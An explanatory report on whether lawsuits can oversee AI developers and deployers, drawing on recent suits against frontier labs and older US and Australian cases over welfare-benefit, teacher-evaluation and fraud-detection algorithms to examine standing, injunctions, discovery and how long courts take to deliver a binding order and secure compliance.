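# Can courts oversee the developers and deployers of advanced AI?

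## What a court must be able to do to oversee an AI system

Judicial oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of lawsuits and court orders to control how organizations build and use AI systems. Judges have done this for years with fairly simple software, such as programs that calculate welfare benefits or score schoolteachers. Since 2023 they have also handled a growing number of lawsuits against frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

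Some plaintiffs are now asking courts to stop or restrict the development of new AI models. In November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California state court to keep five companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Florida had already asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in mid-November (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking, among other things, an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* raised the question of whether anyone can sue before a disaster happens, if the danger is as real as the companies'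 own executives suggest.

Whether a court could do anything useful in a case about an AI system depends on its practical abilities, and the best evidence about those comes from older lawsuits over simpler software.

### Governments and companies, developers and deployers

When the defendant is a government, the court conducts judicial review, examining whether the government acted lawfully. A government may use only the powers that the law gives it. In the United States it also owes people due process, which is roughly notice and a fair chance to object before it takes away something they have a right to. A plaintiff can therefore beat an agency without proving that its software is inaccurate. It may be enough to show that nobody could find out why the software cut a payment.

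Private companies owe the public no such general duty. People sue them in ordinary civil litigation, where the plaintiff has to name a rule of law that the company broke, known as the legal theory of the case. One such theory is negligence, which means that the company was careless and its carelessness caused an injury. Another is a violation of consumer protection law, which forbids misleading or unfair business practices. Judges and legislators made most of these rules long before language models existed, so much of the dispute in AI cases is over whether the rules apply at all.

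It also matters whether the defendant built the system or only uses it. A deployer is a government body or company that uses an AI system on people or in its operations. AI Now Institute's *Current Strategies for Litigating Government Use of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a summary of a 2018 workshop for lawyers and scientists who had fought such cases, reports that agencies often buy their systems from outside vendors, and that policymakers and front-line staff then do not understand how those systems work. The agency has to defend a program that only the vendor can explain, and the vendor may not be a party to the lawsuit. An order against the agency also leaves the vendor free to sell the same program in other states. OpenAI, by contrast, both trains and runs ChatGPT, so a single order could cover both activities.

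### Five tasks and a deadline

Anyone who oversees an AI system, whether a judge or a regulator, has to do five things:

1. Take up the matter. For a court, this means that someone with a right to sue brings a dispute that the court has the power to decide.
2. Learn how the system works, well enough to tell what it does to people and why.
3. Judge the system against a legal standard.
4. Order a change that would actually cure the problem.
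5. Secure compliance with that order.

Courts are at a disadvantage to regulators because they must wait for someone to sue, while a regulator can open an inquiry when it has concerns. Federal judges also do not give abstract legal advice. They refused George Washington's request for an opinion in 1793, as the Supreme Court noted in a 2024 ruling reproduced by FindLaw.

The five tasks are worth little if the court finishes them too late. How much delay is tolerable depends on the harm, since a state can repay lost benefits with interest but no remedy can reverse a death. Delay can also change the ruling itself. In *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues this from the copyright suit that the New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. By May 2026 the court's log of filings had passed 1,300 entries, with no decision in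 sight. In the first months of 2026 the log grew from entry 1,082 to entry 1,266, while over roughly the same period Anthropic's annualized revenue doubled to nearly $20 billion. In Wilf-Townsend's view, the slow pace has tilted these cases toward the developers, because judges hesitate to rule against a practice on which so much money has come to depend.

The argument is persuasive for copyright, where most of the evidence comes from. It is weaker when a plaintiff asks for an urgent order. Wilf-Townsend gives an example in which a federal judge moved quickly to temporarily block the Defense Department from labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also concedes that judges have good reasons to want more facts in novel cases and already have tools for moving faster.

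### One lawsuit from complaint to contempt

Suppose that on March 1 a state agency starts using a program written by a vendor to recalculate everyone's food assistance. Joan Pruitt, a recipient, sees her monthly payment fall from $280 to $90, and the agency's letter gives no reason. The same thing happens to thousands of other households. Pruitt spends the spring and summer on the phone with the agency before finding a legal aid lawyer.

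In November, eight months after the cut, the lawyer files a complaint, a document describing what happened and which law the agency allegedly broke (here, due process). The plaintiff also pays a fee, which the court can waive for someone who cannot afford it, and delivers a copy of the complaint to the defendant (U.S. Courts, *Civil Cases*). A constitutional challenge to a state agency in federal court then goes through much the same stages as a suit against a company.

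Pruitt has to show that she has standing, meaning that she is the right person to bring the suit. In federal court, standing has three parts: the plaintiff has suffered an injury or likely will, the defendant likely caused it or will cause it, and a court order would likely remedy it. Pruitt lost $190 a month, so she easily meets this test. Alarm alone would not be enough. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion wanted a federal agency to restore its restrictions on the drug mifepristone, which they neither prescribed nor used. They argued that the looser rules would make them spend time and money on patients with complications, but all nine justices found that link too speculative, as FindLaw shows. The Court also dismissed the concern that perhaps nobody could sue if these doctors could not.

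That reasoning makes it harder for organizations to sue on the public's behalf. According to The National Law Review's *SCOTUS Update*, they may have standing when a defendant damages their core activities, but not when it harms only their issue advocacy. A food bank with longer lines might have standing to sue Pruitt's agency, though the doctors' defeat makes even that uncertain. A group that campaigns against automated welfare decisions probably would not. Critics object that judges can bend the three parts of the test to reach almost any result; *The Court Continues to Confuse Standing* calls them "malleable". State courts set their own rules on who may sue, so a plaintiff whom a federal judge would turn away can sometimes sue in state court.

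A court may also dismiss a case because it was brought too early. If Pruitt had sued when the agency first announced that it was thinking about new software, a judge might have found the dispute unripe because it still depended on events that might never happen. The Supreme Court disposed of *Trump v. New York* this way in 2020. The president had announced a plan to exclude immigrants without lawful status from the population count that determines each state's seats in Congress, and states and other plaintiffs sued before anyone knew how far the government could carry it out. The Court found the case "riddled with contingencies and speculation", in the text reprinted in Oregon State University's *Trump v. New York* (2020), and ordered its dismissal without deciding whether the plan was legal. *Prudence or Abdication* traces an older test to *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner*, in which judges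 consider whether the issues are fit for decision and how much hardship waiting would cause. The hardship question may help people who fear a harm that no later ruling could undo. Still, standing and ripeness both favor plaintiffs who have already been hurt, which is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants a court to act before the harm occurs.

Pruitt's lawyer sues on behalf of every household whose benefits the program cut. In a class action like this, a few named people represent a large group, and one judgment covers them all. Otherwise the agency could restore Pruitt's $190 and leave the other cuts in place. But federal courts limit who can collect damages in a class action. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government sanctions list, but had sent misleading reports on only 1,853 of them to outside businesses.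 According to vLex's *Transunion LLC v. Ramirez*, the Court held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm from the flags in their files. JD Supra notes that every class member needs standing to collect individual damages. A person with a wrong score that nobody has yet acted on may therefore be unable to collect damages in federal court.

The agency moves to dismiss, arguing that it broke no law even if every fact in the complaint is true. Many cases end at this stage. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a trade secret suit by the developer xAI against OpenAI because xAI, on its second attempt, had still not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). A plaintiff who suspects that something is wrong inside a company's software therefore has to say what it is before being allowed to inspect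 the software.

Pruitt survives the motion in month 12 and can begin discovery, the court-backed power of each side to obtain documents, data and testimony from the other before trial. Her lawyer demands the program's formula, the error reports and the emails in which officials discussed them. The vendor objects that the formula is a trade secret, so the judge issues a protective order that lets only Pruitt's lawyer and her expert see it. The judge may also appoint a special master, an outside person who handles technical questions or, later, supervises compliance. Courts learn much of what they know about an AI system through discovery, but the public may never hear of it because the material the two sides exchange is not part of the trial record, as U.S. Courts points out.

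Pruitt cannot wait years for her groceries, so her lawyer also asks for a preliminary injunction. This is a court order to act, or to stop acting, while the case is still undecided. (Florida calls it a temporary injunction, and it is what the state wants against OpenAI, as Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reported.) A plaintiff can ask for one on the first day, before any discovery, but then has to persuade the judge with whatever evidence is at hand. In federal court the plaintiff must show four things:

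- she is likely to win the case in the end;
- she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides favors her;
- the order would serve the public interest.

*An Empirical Look at Preliminary Injunctions* (2017) explains that harm is irreparable when no later remedy, usually money, would make up for it. Pruitt has a good argument that the harm here is irreparable, because back payments will not undo a winter of missed meals. Federal agencies must meet the same four-part test unless Congress clearly provides an easier one. The Supreme Court held the National Labor Relations Board to that test in 2024, as Justia's *Starbucks Need Not Rehire Pro-Union Employees, Supreme Court Rules* recounts.

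A plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 case about the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California. Environmental groups said that the sonar injured whales and dolphins. Lower courts had ordered the Navy to shut it down whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, reasoning that plaintiffs with a strong case needed to show only a possibility of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court rejected that standard and added that even likely harm to the animals would not outweigh the Navy's need for realistic training. Justia's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc., 555 U.S. 7 (2008)* (2008) also records that the Court did not expect the Navy to wait until its training had actually suffered, since by then it might be too late. People who fear an AI catastrophe would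 like to make the same argument, but in *Winter* it helped the defendant. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, would have let a very strong legal case make up for a lower likelihood of harm. The majority's rule is poorly suited to a small chance of an enormous harm, because the plaintiff has to show that the harm is likely before its size can count for much.

In month 15 the judge grants the injunction, which requires the agency to restore the old payments for now. The agency appeals and asks the higher court for a stay, an order that would suspend the injunction in the meantime. A stay can leave a winning plaintiff with no practical benefit. In the mifepristone case, a Texas judge in effect ordered the drug off the market in 2023, but an appeals court suspended part of that order, and the Supreme Court then suspended all of it. The drug remained available, and in 2024 the plaintiffs lost for lack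 of standing. In Pruitt's case, the appeals court refuses the stay.

The two sides settle in month 31. According to U.S. Courts, the overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, either by settlement or by a judge's ruling, such as summary judgment, which a judge grants when the important facts are not in dispute and the law clearly favors one side. Pruitt's agency promises to replace the program within six months, and the judge turns the promise into a court order. When month 37 passes with no new program, her lawyer asks the judge to hold the agency in contempt. A contempt finding lets a judge punish those who disobey a court, usually with fines that grow until they obey. The replacement arrives in month 44.

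### Two clocks

Pruitt's case shows why a court's speed should be measured in more than one way. The time to first binding order, 15 months in her case, runs from the start of the harm to the first court order that limited the system. The time to compliance, 44 months in her case, runs from the start of the harm until the defendant replaced, repaired or ended the system as ordered or agreed. Both are needed because the court looks fairly quick if only the injunction is counted, and counting only the replacement leaves out that most of the households had their money back long before.

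Both clocks start with the harm because people also go hungry in the time before they find a lawyer. Counting from the complaint would make the courts look faster than they are. An order that a higher court suspends before it takes effect does not stop either clock, since it limits nothing. If the defendant drops the system before any judge rules, the case has no time to first binding order, even if the lawsuit was the reason. In a suit that aims to prevent a first disaster, the order has to come before either clock starts.

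Most of the cases with enough detail for these measurements are American, because US discovery makes internal documents and testimony public more often than procedures in most other legal systems do, and US class actions combine thousands of small injuries into one case that lawyers can afford to pursue. Relying on American cases may make courts look more capable than they are in countries where plaintiffs have no comparable right to a defendant's files.

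## US lawsuits that stopped algorithms in disability care and teacher evaluation

Joan Pruitt is fictional, but real plaintiffs have brought cases much like hers. In Idaho and Arkansas, disabled people sued state agencies over software that cut the help they received at home. In Houston, teachers sued a school district that used secret scores to help decide whom to fire. All three groups forced a change. The Idaho case is by far the longest, because the state has still not delivered the new system it promised in 2016.

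### How Idaho put a price on care

Idaho's Medicaid program, which the state and federal governments jointly fund, pays for services that let adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. About 3,600 people were receiving these services when participants challenged the program. Each person gets an annual budget and must choose services that fit within it.

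The state calculated these budgets with a program it called the budget tool. An assessor visited the person, filled in a form of about six pages on needs such as feeding and mobility, and entered the answers into the program. The program began with a starting sum and added or subtracted a set amount for each answer. In its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho gave the example of a plaintiff known as K.C., whose budget started at $24,476.75. The program subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach a total.

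On July 1, 2011, the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare sent notices that lowered some people's budgets without explaining why. Several of them sued in January 2012. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents them, says on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* page that the department at first called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets" and would not disclose its formula. The Associated Press (2016) reported that the state later offered to show the information to the 12 residents then involved if they promised to keep it secret. They refused and continued the lawsuit.

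Judge B. Lynn Winmill issued an injunction that restored the plaintiffs' budgets to their level before July 2011 and barred new reductions until the department sent proper notices and let people copy the documents behind the calculation. The first binding order came between January 2012 and April 2013, roughly 7 to 21 months after the cuts. Winmill extended the injunction to the whole class in 2014, at least two and a half years after the cuts.

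The plaintiffs argued that the state had violated procedural due process. A federal appeals court agreed in 2015 that people already receiving these benefits have a property interest in them, so the state cannot reduce them without fair procedures. The state's notices failed because they did not tell people why their budgets had gone down, so people had nothing specific to dispute. The department drafted three versions of the notice, and Winmill rejected all of them.

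### What the plaintiffs found in the budget tool

Discovery showed that the state had built the tool from poor records and had hardly checked it since. The department started with data on 3,512 participants from 2009 and 2010 and threw out about 1,300 records that were plainly wrong. Many of the others had identification numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and one listed a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original number. The department did not find out at the time why the last batch had failed, but a later analysis showed that important assessment data were missing. One region of the state was also underrepresented in the 733 records.

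The department argued that its final sample was still large enough to be statistically significant. Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested unknown ones and a lack of quality control. That inference is reasonable, although it does not measure how wrong any budget was. Better evidence came from the department's own staff, who estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to between 10% and 15% of participants, or hundreds of people. When employees reviewed the tool's figures, 62% of the budgets they reviewed went up. The department then abolished the review. The 62% probably overstates the program's overall error rate, since people who think their budget is too low have more reason to request a review, but it was a strong sign that something was wrong.

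The department knew that it should recalculate the tool every year but had not done so. One of its managers testified that the department had meant to test the tool regularly but stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit. An agency's lawyers may fear that a test will produce evidence for the other side. Because of that caution, the department kept using a tool with known weaknesses for years without testing it.

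The appeals process was also too difficult for most people who wanted to use it. They had to show that they needed more money for their "health and safety", which the department had never defined, and the department did not explain its refusals. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator. When a lawyer asked what the department did to ensure that people with no one to help them could appeal, the manager said she was not aware of anything.

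The department also kept a key document out of the appeal hearings. Assessors scored some of each person's abilities in a booklet owned by the publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, then copied the scores by hand onto worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the booklet's questions and answers but could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing, because the publisher wanted to protect its sales and keep people from preparing for the test.

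Winmill used the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. A judge weighs three things:

- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the current procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
- what the safeguard would cost the government.

The booklet was an easy case under that test because nobody can prove a scoring error without using the score sheet, and a protective order could address most of the publisher's concerns.

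In March 2016, Winmill went beyond procedure in one respect, holding that the tool was so unreliable that its use arbitrarily deprived people of their property, which itself violated due process. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix the tool, and he did not choose between them. He gave the department 90 days to submit plans for improving and regularly testing it, defining "health and safety", making the booklet available, and finding each person a competent helper before confirming a cut. He rejected the argument that the budget limits discriminated on their face against people with developmental disabilities.

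Both sides agreed to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016), which gave participants the right to inspect and copy the state's past, present and future budget models, along with the software and data behind them. This included information the state had once called a trade secret.

### A replacement that never arrived

In the *KW Settlement Agreement* (2016), the department promised to develop a new way of setting budgets. The goal was to finish within two years, and if the department took more than three, the plaintiffs could ask Winmill to set a deadline. He approved the agreement in January 2017 and kept the power to enforce it.

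The department missed the three-year mark in January 2020. It asked for an extension to 2023, and then to 2024 after the COVID-19 pandemic began. The plaintiffs wanted it to finish in 120 days. According to the district court's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2020), the settlement called for changes to the services themselves besides a new budget tool, and an advocacy group for disabled people agreed that those changes would take years. But a researcher at the consulting organization working on the project said that the tool alone would need only about eight months. Meanwhile, the state was still using the tool that Winmill had found unconstitutional. He decided to give the new tool a shorter deadline than the other reforms, and in December 2020 he set it at June 2022.

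The department missed that deadline too. It had chosen the Supports Intensity Scale, an assessment published by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. In 2021 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the state to let people see the manual assessors use to score the answers. The department was willing, but the publisher refused and in April 2023 gave notice that it would not renew its contract with the state's vendor. That August a magistrate judge, Candy Dale, ruled that the state could not impose a blanket ban on releasing the manual. She wrote in the district court's *Memorandum Decision and Order (Dkt. 577)* (2023) that without the manual the assessment was a "black box", because people could see some of what went in and what came out but not how one led to the other. She did not require the state to give the manual to every participant, but suggested releasing it,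 or the relevant parts, to people who had received notice of a cut and were deciding whether to appeal, or else providing a trained independent assessor to help them. The publisher would not let participants have the manual under any circumstances, and the state had to look for another tool.

The publisher was not a party to the case, so it could leave Idaho and keep its other customers. According to the ACLU of Idaho, 20 states and the District of Columbia were using the same assessment at the time.

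The department was only partly to blame for the delay. A working group that included the plaintiffs' own lawyers had evaluated the assessment before the state chose it, and apparently nobody had asked whether the manual could be public. A pandemic relief law had also given Idaho extra federal Medicaid money on conditions that, by the department's account, required it to run the old and new assessments side by side for a time. The department considered this too much of a burden, and it was at fault for putting off the new tool until after March 2024 on its own, without looking for more funding or asking the judge to move his deadline.

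A state official has since given a different explanation. According to the Idaho Senate Health and Welfare Committee's *Minutes* (2026), she told senators that the department halted the new tool in 2022 after finding that it was not transparent enough. The court's version is more convincing because it draws on the department's own sworn statements, and because in 2023 the department was still asking the court to keep the manual from participants.

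Winmill appointed a special master in late 2024 to help the two sides choose and introduce a tool. On March 31, 2025, he held the department in contempt. The agreement had become part of a court order, so breaking it meant disobeying the court. The department argued that it had done nearly everything it could, and Winmill called that argument "a close call" before rejecting it. He imposed a mild penalty, requiring the department to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one year of monitoring its work. He refused to change the rules for setting budgets in the meantime because he thought that would slow the department down further. After more than 13 years on the case, he admitted in the district court's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements" meant to reform large parts of a state agency.

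By September 2025 the state had narrowed its search to three possible tools and asked disabled people and parents to help rate them, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!*. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *What's New* lists a final recommendation in February 2026 and information about a pilot in October. But in March the same official who spoke to the senators said introducing the new budgeting tool and services would probably take several years, because the state still had to procure a contract. By December 2026 the time to compliance had passed 185 months and was still increasing.

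That number is misleading about what happened to the plaintiffs, because the injunction and then the settlement kept their budgets at the earlier, higher level throughout. In *About the KW Lawsuit*, the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare promises people the highest budget they have received on or since July 1, 2011, until the new system is ready. For someone whose budget the state cut that summer, the first order largely ended the harm, and the later missed deadlines did not bring it back. This is the strongest evidence in the case that courts can be useful even when they are bad at getting an institution to rebuild its software. The state could stop the reductions by going back to figures it already had, but replacing the tool required a consultant, a publisher, federal approval, new services and money from the legislature.

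The freeze had limits. People who joined the program later had no earlier budget to fall back on, so the old tool presumably set their starting point. The order also protected budgets without ensuring that enough people were willing to do the work. In 2022 the legislature had approved extra money for new services connected to the settlement. When the new system failed to arrive, the state used the money to raise care providers' pay temporarily. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) described that funding as no longer relevant and open to removal. Lawmakers then cut provider pay by $21.8 million, according to the Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026). Together with an earlier cut, this lowered the rates by 10%, though they remained 33% higher than four years before. One provider said that any further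 cuts would probably force her to close. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer warned legislators that they were inviting more litigation, according to the Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho governor approves $22M in Medicaid disability budget cuts*.

### Arkansas and the rule that came back

Arkansas had a similar program but a different legal problem. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used professional judgment to decide how many hours of help they needed. Nurses still asked the questions after that, but the state used an algorithm to place each person in a category with a fixed number of hours, based on about 60 of the answers. In *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), the journalist Colin Lecher described Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose help fell from 56 hours a week to 32.

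Seven people, including Bradley Ledgerwood, for whom the case is named, sued the Arkansas Department of Human Services in January 2017. They had lost an average of 43% of their care hours. They described going without food, remaining in soiled clothes and missing treatments, and no later payment could make up for that. A county judge, Wendell Griffen, quickly issued a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs. This first binding order came a little over a year after the new system started.

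The lawsuit also exposed serious mistakes in the software. Lecher reported that the vendor that implemented the formula had used a version that did not account for diabetes problems, and that a separate coding error involving cerebral palsy produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by giving them too few hours. One of the algorithm's designers explained this in court under questioning from the plaintiffs' lawyer. The agency's staff had been unable to tell people why their hours had dropped.

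The plaintiffs won because the department had not given proper public notice of the formula, not because of these errors. Arkansas law requires an agency to tell the public about a new rule and invite comments before adopting it. The department had published a notice about changes to its home care program without disclosing that a formula would replace the nurses' judgment. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the temporary order in November 2017 because the plaintiffs were likely to win on that point. In May 2018 Griffen permanently barred the department from using the formula, about 28 months after it took effect.

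This theory appeals to plaintiffs because they only have to compare what the agency told the public with what it then did, not show that the formula treats anyone unfairly. A judge can make that comparison without any technical knowledge.

It also made the formula easy for the department to restore. Within days the department adopted an emergency rule that brought back the same formula, this time by name. Griffen regarded that as deliberate disobedience, held the department in contempt and blocked the new rule. The state Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in 2019. Griffen's frustration is understandable, but he had ruled against the way the department adopted the formula, and adopting it again by another route was arguably a natural response to such a ruling. An order barring the formula until the department had shown that it worked would have been harder to get around, but the plaintiffs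 had not won on that ground.

The state dropped the formula anyway. From January 2019 it used a new assessment, run by the company Optum, to help decide who qualified, and nurses calculated each person's hours from a table of how long tasks such as bathing and eating should take. The time to compliance was therefore about 36 months. The replacement was still standardized and could still give a person too little help, but people could at least see which tasks the nurse had counted and how many minutes each was worth. They could not do that when the formula simply assigned them a category. The lawsuit probably deserves much of the credit for that change, even though the state won the final ruling on contempt.

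### Houston's secret teacher scores

The Houston school district used a more complicated system, paying the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had added to students' test results, compared with what the company's statistical model predicted. By the 2011–12 school year, these scores counted in teachers' formal evaluations, and a low score could contribute to a teacher losing their job. Neither the teachers nor the district could calculate the scores themselves, because SAS treated its software as a trade secret.

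The teachers' union and several of its members sued in 2014 on multiple constitutional grounds. The results show why lawyers in these cases prefer to argue about procedure. In May 2017 the federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, rejected the claim that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for judging teachers. The Constitution lets a government use crude methods as long as they have some rational connection to a legitimate goal, and a score that gives even a little information about teaching can meet that standard. He also rejected the teachers' claim of unequal treatment.

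But Smith allowed the procedural due process claim to go to trial. A teacher facing dismissal has a right to a meaningful chance to dispute the reasons, and these teachers could not check whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly. Under a protective order, their expert had seen far more of SAS's code than any teacher could, and still could not reproduce the scores. The district had also admitted that it would not promptly correct a score it knew to be wrong. Each teacher's score depended on data about the others, so correcting one meant paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's. Smith concluded that a teacher could not verify one score without access to the data behind all of them.

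He did not think that this required SAS to publish its code. He reasoned that a company may keep its secrets, but a public employer may not fire people on the basis of secrets they cannot check, so the remedy is to end the policy. This solved the trade secret problem here because the defendant was a government with other ways to evaluate its staff. AI companies also invoke trade secrets when people sue them, but the secret in those cases usually belongs to the defendant, so the court cannot leave it undisclosed as easily.

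The case never reached trial. In October 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of such scores as long as the scores could not be verified, and it paid the union's legal costs. The district's contract with SAS had already lapsed in 2016, after the school board failed to agree on a renewal. The case has no time to first binding order, because Smith's ruling allowed the claim to continue but did not order the district to do anything. The time to compliance was about six years, from the first evaluations that used the scores to the settlement. The agreement covered future dismissals, so it did little for teachers who had lost their jobs in the system's early years.

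### Why the plaintiffs argued about procedure

Procedural arguments were the most dependable in all three cases. The Arkansas plaintiffs won because the public had no advance notice of the formula, and the Houston teachers defeated the district's attempt to end the case because they could not check their scores. The Idaho court rejected the state's notices because they gave no reasons. Only the Idaho judge also held that the algorithm itself was too unreliable to use, and he had unusually good evidence from the state's own records and testimony. In the Houston case, Judge Smith was willing to let the district use a method that might be wrong much of the time.

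Courts have good reason to rule on procedure. Judges know far more about fair notice than about building budget models, and a procedural ruling lets them avoid choosing between experts. It also helps plaintiffs who have little money, because the agency holds the information and has to produce an explanation. The Idaho plaintiffs still needed a great deal of legal work. In 2016, Winmill awarded their lawyers more than $400,000 in interim fees and remarked that the department had fought them on every issue.

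The weakness of a procedural ruling is that an agency can respond with better paperwork. Arkansas did so within days. Houston could still use a score that teachers were able to verify, whether or not the score was any good. Idaho drafted a much more detailed budget notice for its second assessment, listing each answer, its score and the steps for converting scores to dollars, and argued that the notice made the manual unnecessary.

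Yet some of the three theories were harder for agencies to escape than others. An agency can cure a defect in rulemaking by redoing the rulemaking. Due process applies each time the government takes something away, so the Idaho plaintiffs could invoke it against the new tool as well as the old one. They won a second victory, over the manual, without filing a new lawsuit, because the settlement had left Winmill in charge. As a result, Idaho lost its replacement tool and had to go "back to square one", as the state's budget overview put it. When a court insists on transparency, there may be no vendor willing to sell a transparent product, at least for a while.

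These cases also had a limited effect on other states. A disabled Nebraskan sued over another new assessment system in 2026, according to the Wisconsin Board for People with Developmental Disabilities' *2026 Federal Funding Fallout* (2026). People would have less reason to keep bringing such suits if the earlier rulings had led every state to test and explain its software before using it.

### Were these cases too easy?

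A skeptic could say that these lawsuits have little to do with advanced AI. Idaho's tool did little more than add and subtract. Each plaintiff had a letter showing what they had lost, and judges were reviewing cuts to welfare benefits long before anyone used software to make them.

The first part of the objection is weaker than it looks. Idaho's formula was simple, but it failed because of missing records, skipped tests and scores that assessors copied by hand. These problems were hard to see from the outside, and it took years of litigation to bring them together. Houston's system was much more complex, which helped the teachers. Even an expert with special access could not reproduce a score, so the district could hardly claim that an ordinary teacher had a fair chance to dispute one. A government that used a large language model to cut benefits would find its decisions even harder to defend,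 because its staff could probably not say why the model had reached a particular answer. The agency might respond by having an employee sign off on every decision. That should satisfy a judge only if the employee really reviews the case, and Idaho's 62% figure suggests that a real review can change a lot of outcomes.

The second part is much stronger. These plaintiffs knew that something had happened to them, when it had happened and roughly what they had lost. Even so, most of them had lived with the cuts for months before a judge stepped in. People falsely accused of fraud by an automated system have often gone to court only after losing money, to seek compensation. Someone who fears that an AI model will cause a disaster next year has no agency letter or reduced budget to show a judge. And because due process binds governments, none of the three constitutional or rulemaking theories would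 work against OpenAI or Anthropic over how they train a model.

In all three cases, there was also a safe alternative to the algorithm. Winmill could order Idaho to pay the old budgets, Griffen could order Arkansas to have nurses decide care hours again, and Houston could evaluate teachers by watching them teach. These methods had flaws, but people had used them for years and knew roughly what to expect. A judge can quickly order a return to an older method without understanding the algorithm. The equivalent is much less clear for an AI model that millions of people already use, or for one that a company has released for anyone to download.

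## Lawsuits for compensation after automated debt and fraud systems had done their harm

The care recipients in Idaho and Arkansas won injunctions because their states were still underpaying them and a judge could order the states to stop. In Michigan and Australia, automated systems accused people of owing the government money, and the government collected it. This happened to tens of thousands of people in Michigan and hundreds of thousands in Australia. Both governments had stopped using the systems by the time the main court rulings came, so most of the argument was about compensation.

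### How the two systems produced false debts

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 and wanted it to decide as many cases as possible without staff. The software looked for fraud with logic trees (chains of if-then rules). According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), claimants who failed to return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers received a finding of fraud.

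People who later sued said that the questionnaires did not explain what the agency suspected, and that the agency sent them only to claimants' online accounts, without a letter or email to alert them. A person who had found work and stopped claiming had little reason to log in. If the people who sued are right, MiDAS treated an unread message as evidence of dishonesty.

Grant Bauserman collected benefits until March 2014. That December the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910, including penalties and interest. He protested online, but the agency took his tax refund the following June anyway. Michigan Public's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek* (2022) reported that as many as 40,000 people may have been affected by the system's failures. The agency reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement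 and found that 93% were wrong.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare service, with their tax records. Benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax records covered longer periods, so the program spread the total evenly over the fortnights, a method the government called income averaging.

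A simplified case with invented rates shows the problem. A woman is out of work for the first half of the year and receives $550 a fortnight in benefits. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming and earns $26,000 by the end of the year. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The program divides $26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the first $100 of income doesn't affect the benefit and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents, an income of $1,000 would have cut her benefit by $450. The program therefore calculates 13 overpayments of $450 and bills her for $5,850.

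She could avoid the bill by sending in payslips or bank statements, sometimes from years earlier. If she did not, the government charged her a debt based on the assumption, which it could collect from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia wrote that the flaw should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials, since many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

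### Seven years on whether Bauserman could sue

Bauserman filed a class action in September 2015, a month after the agency switched off MiDAS's automatic fraud findings. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings against him "null and void" and then returned his money. It also repaid Teddy Broe, who joined the case later and had missed the agency's messages because they went to an account he no longer used.

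Repaying a plaintiff can end a lawsuit, because courts generally dismiss a case as moot once the plaintiff has received everything the court could award. The agency may have refunded Bauserman simply because it had finished reviewing his file, but the refund would still have ended his case if he had asked only for his money back. He also sought damages for losing his property without a fair hearing, and the refund did not satisfy that claim.

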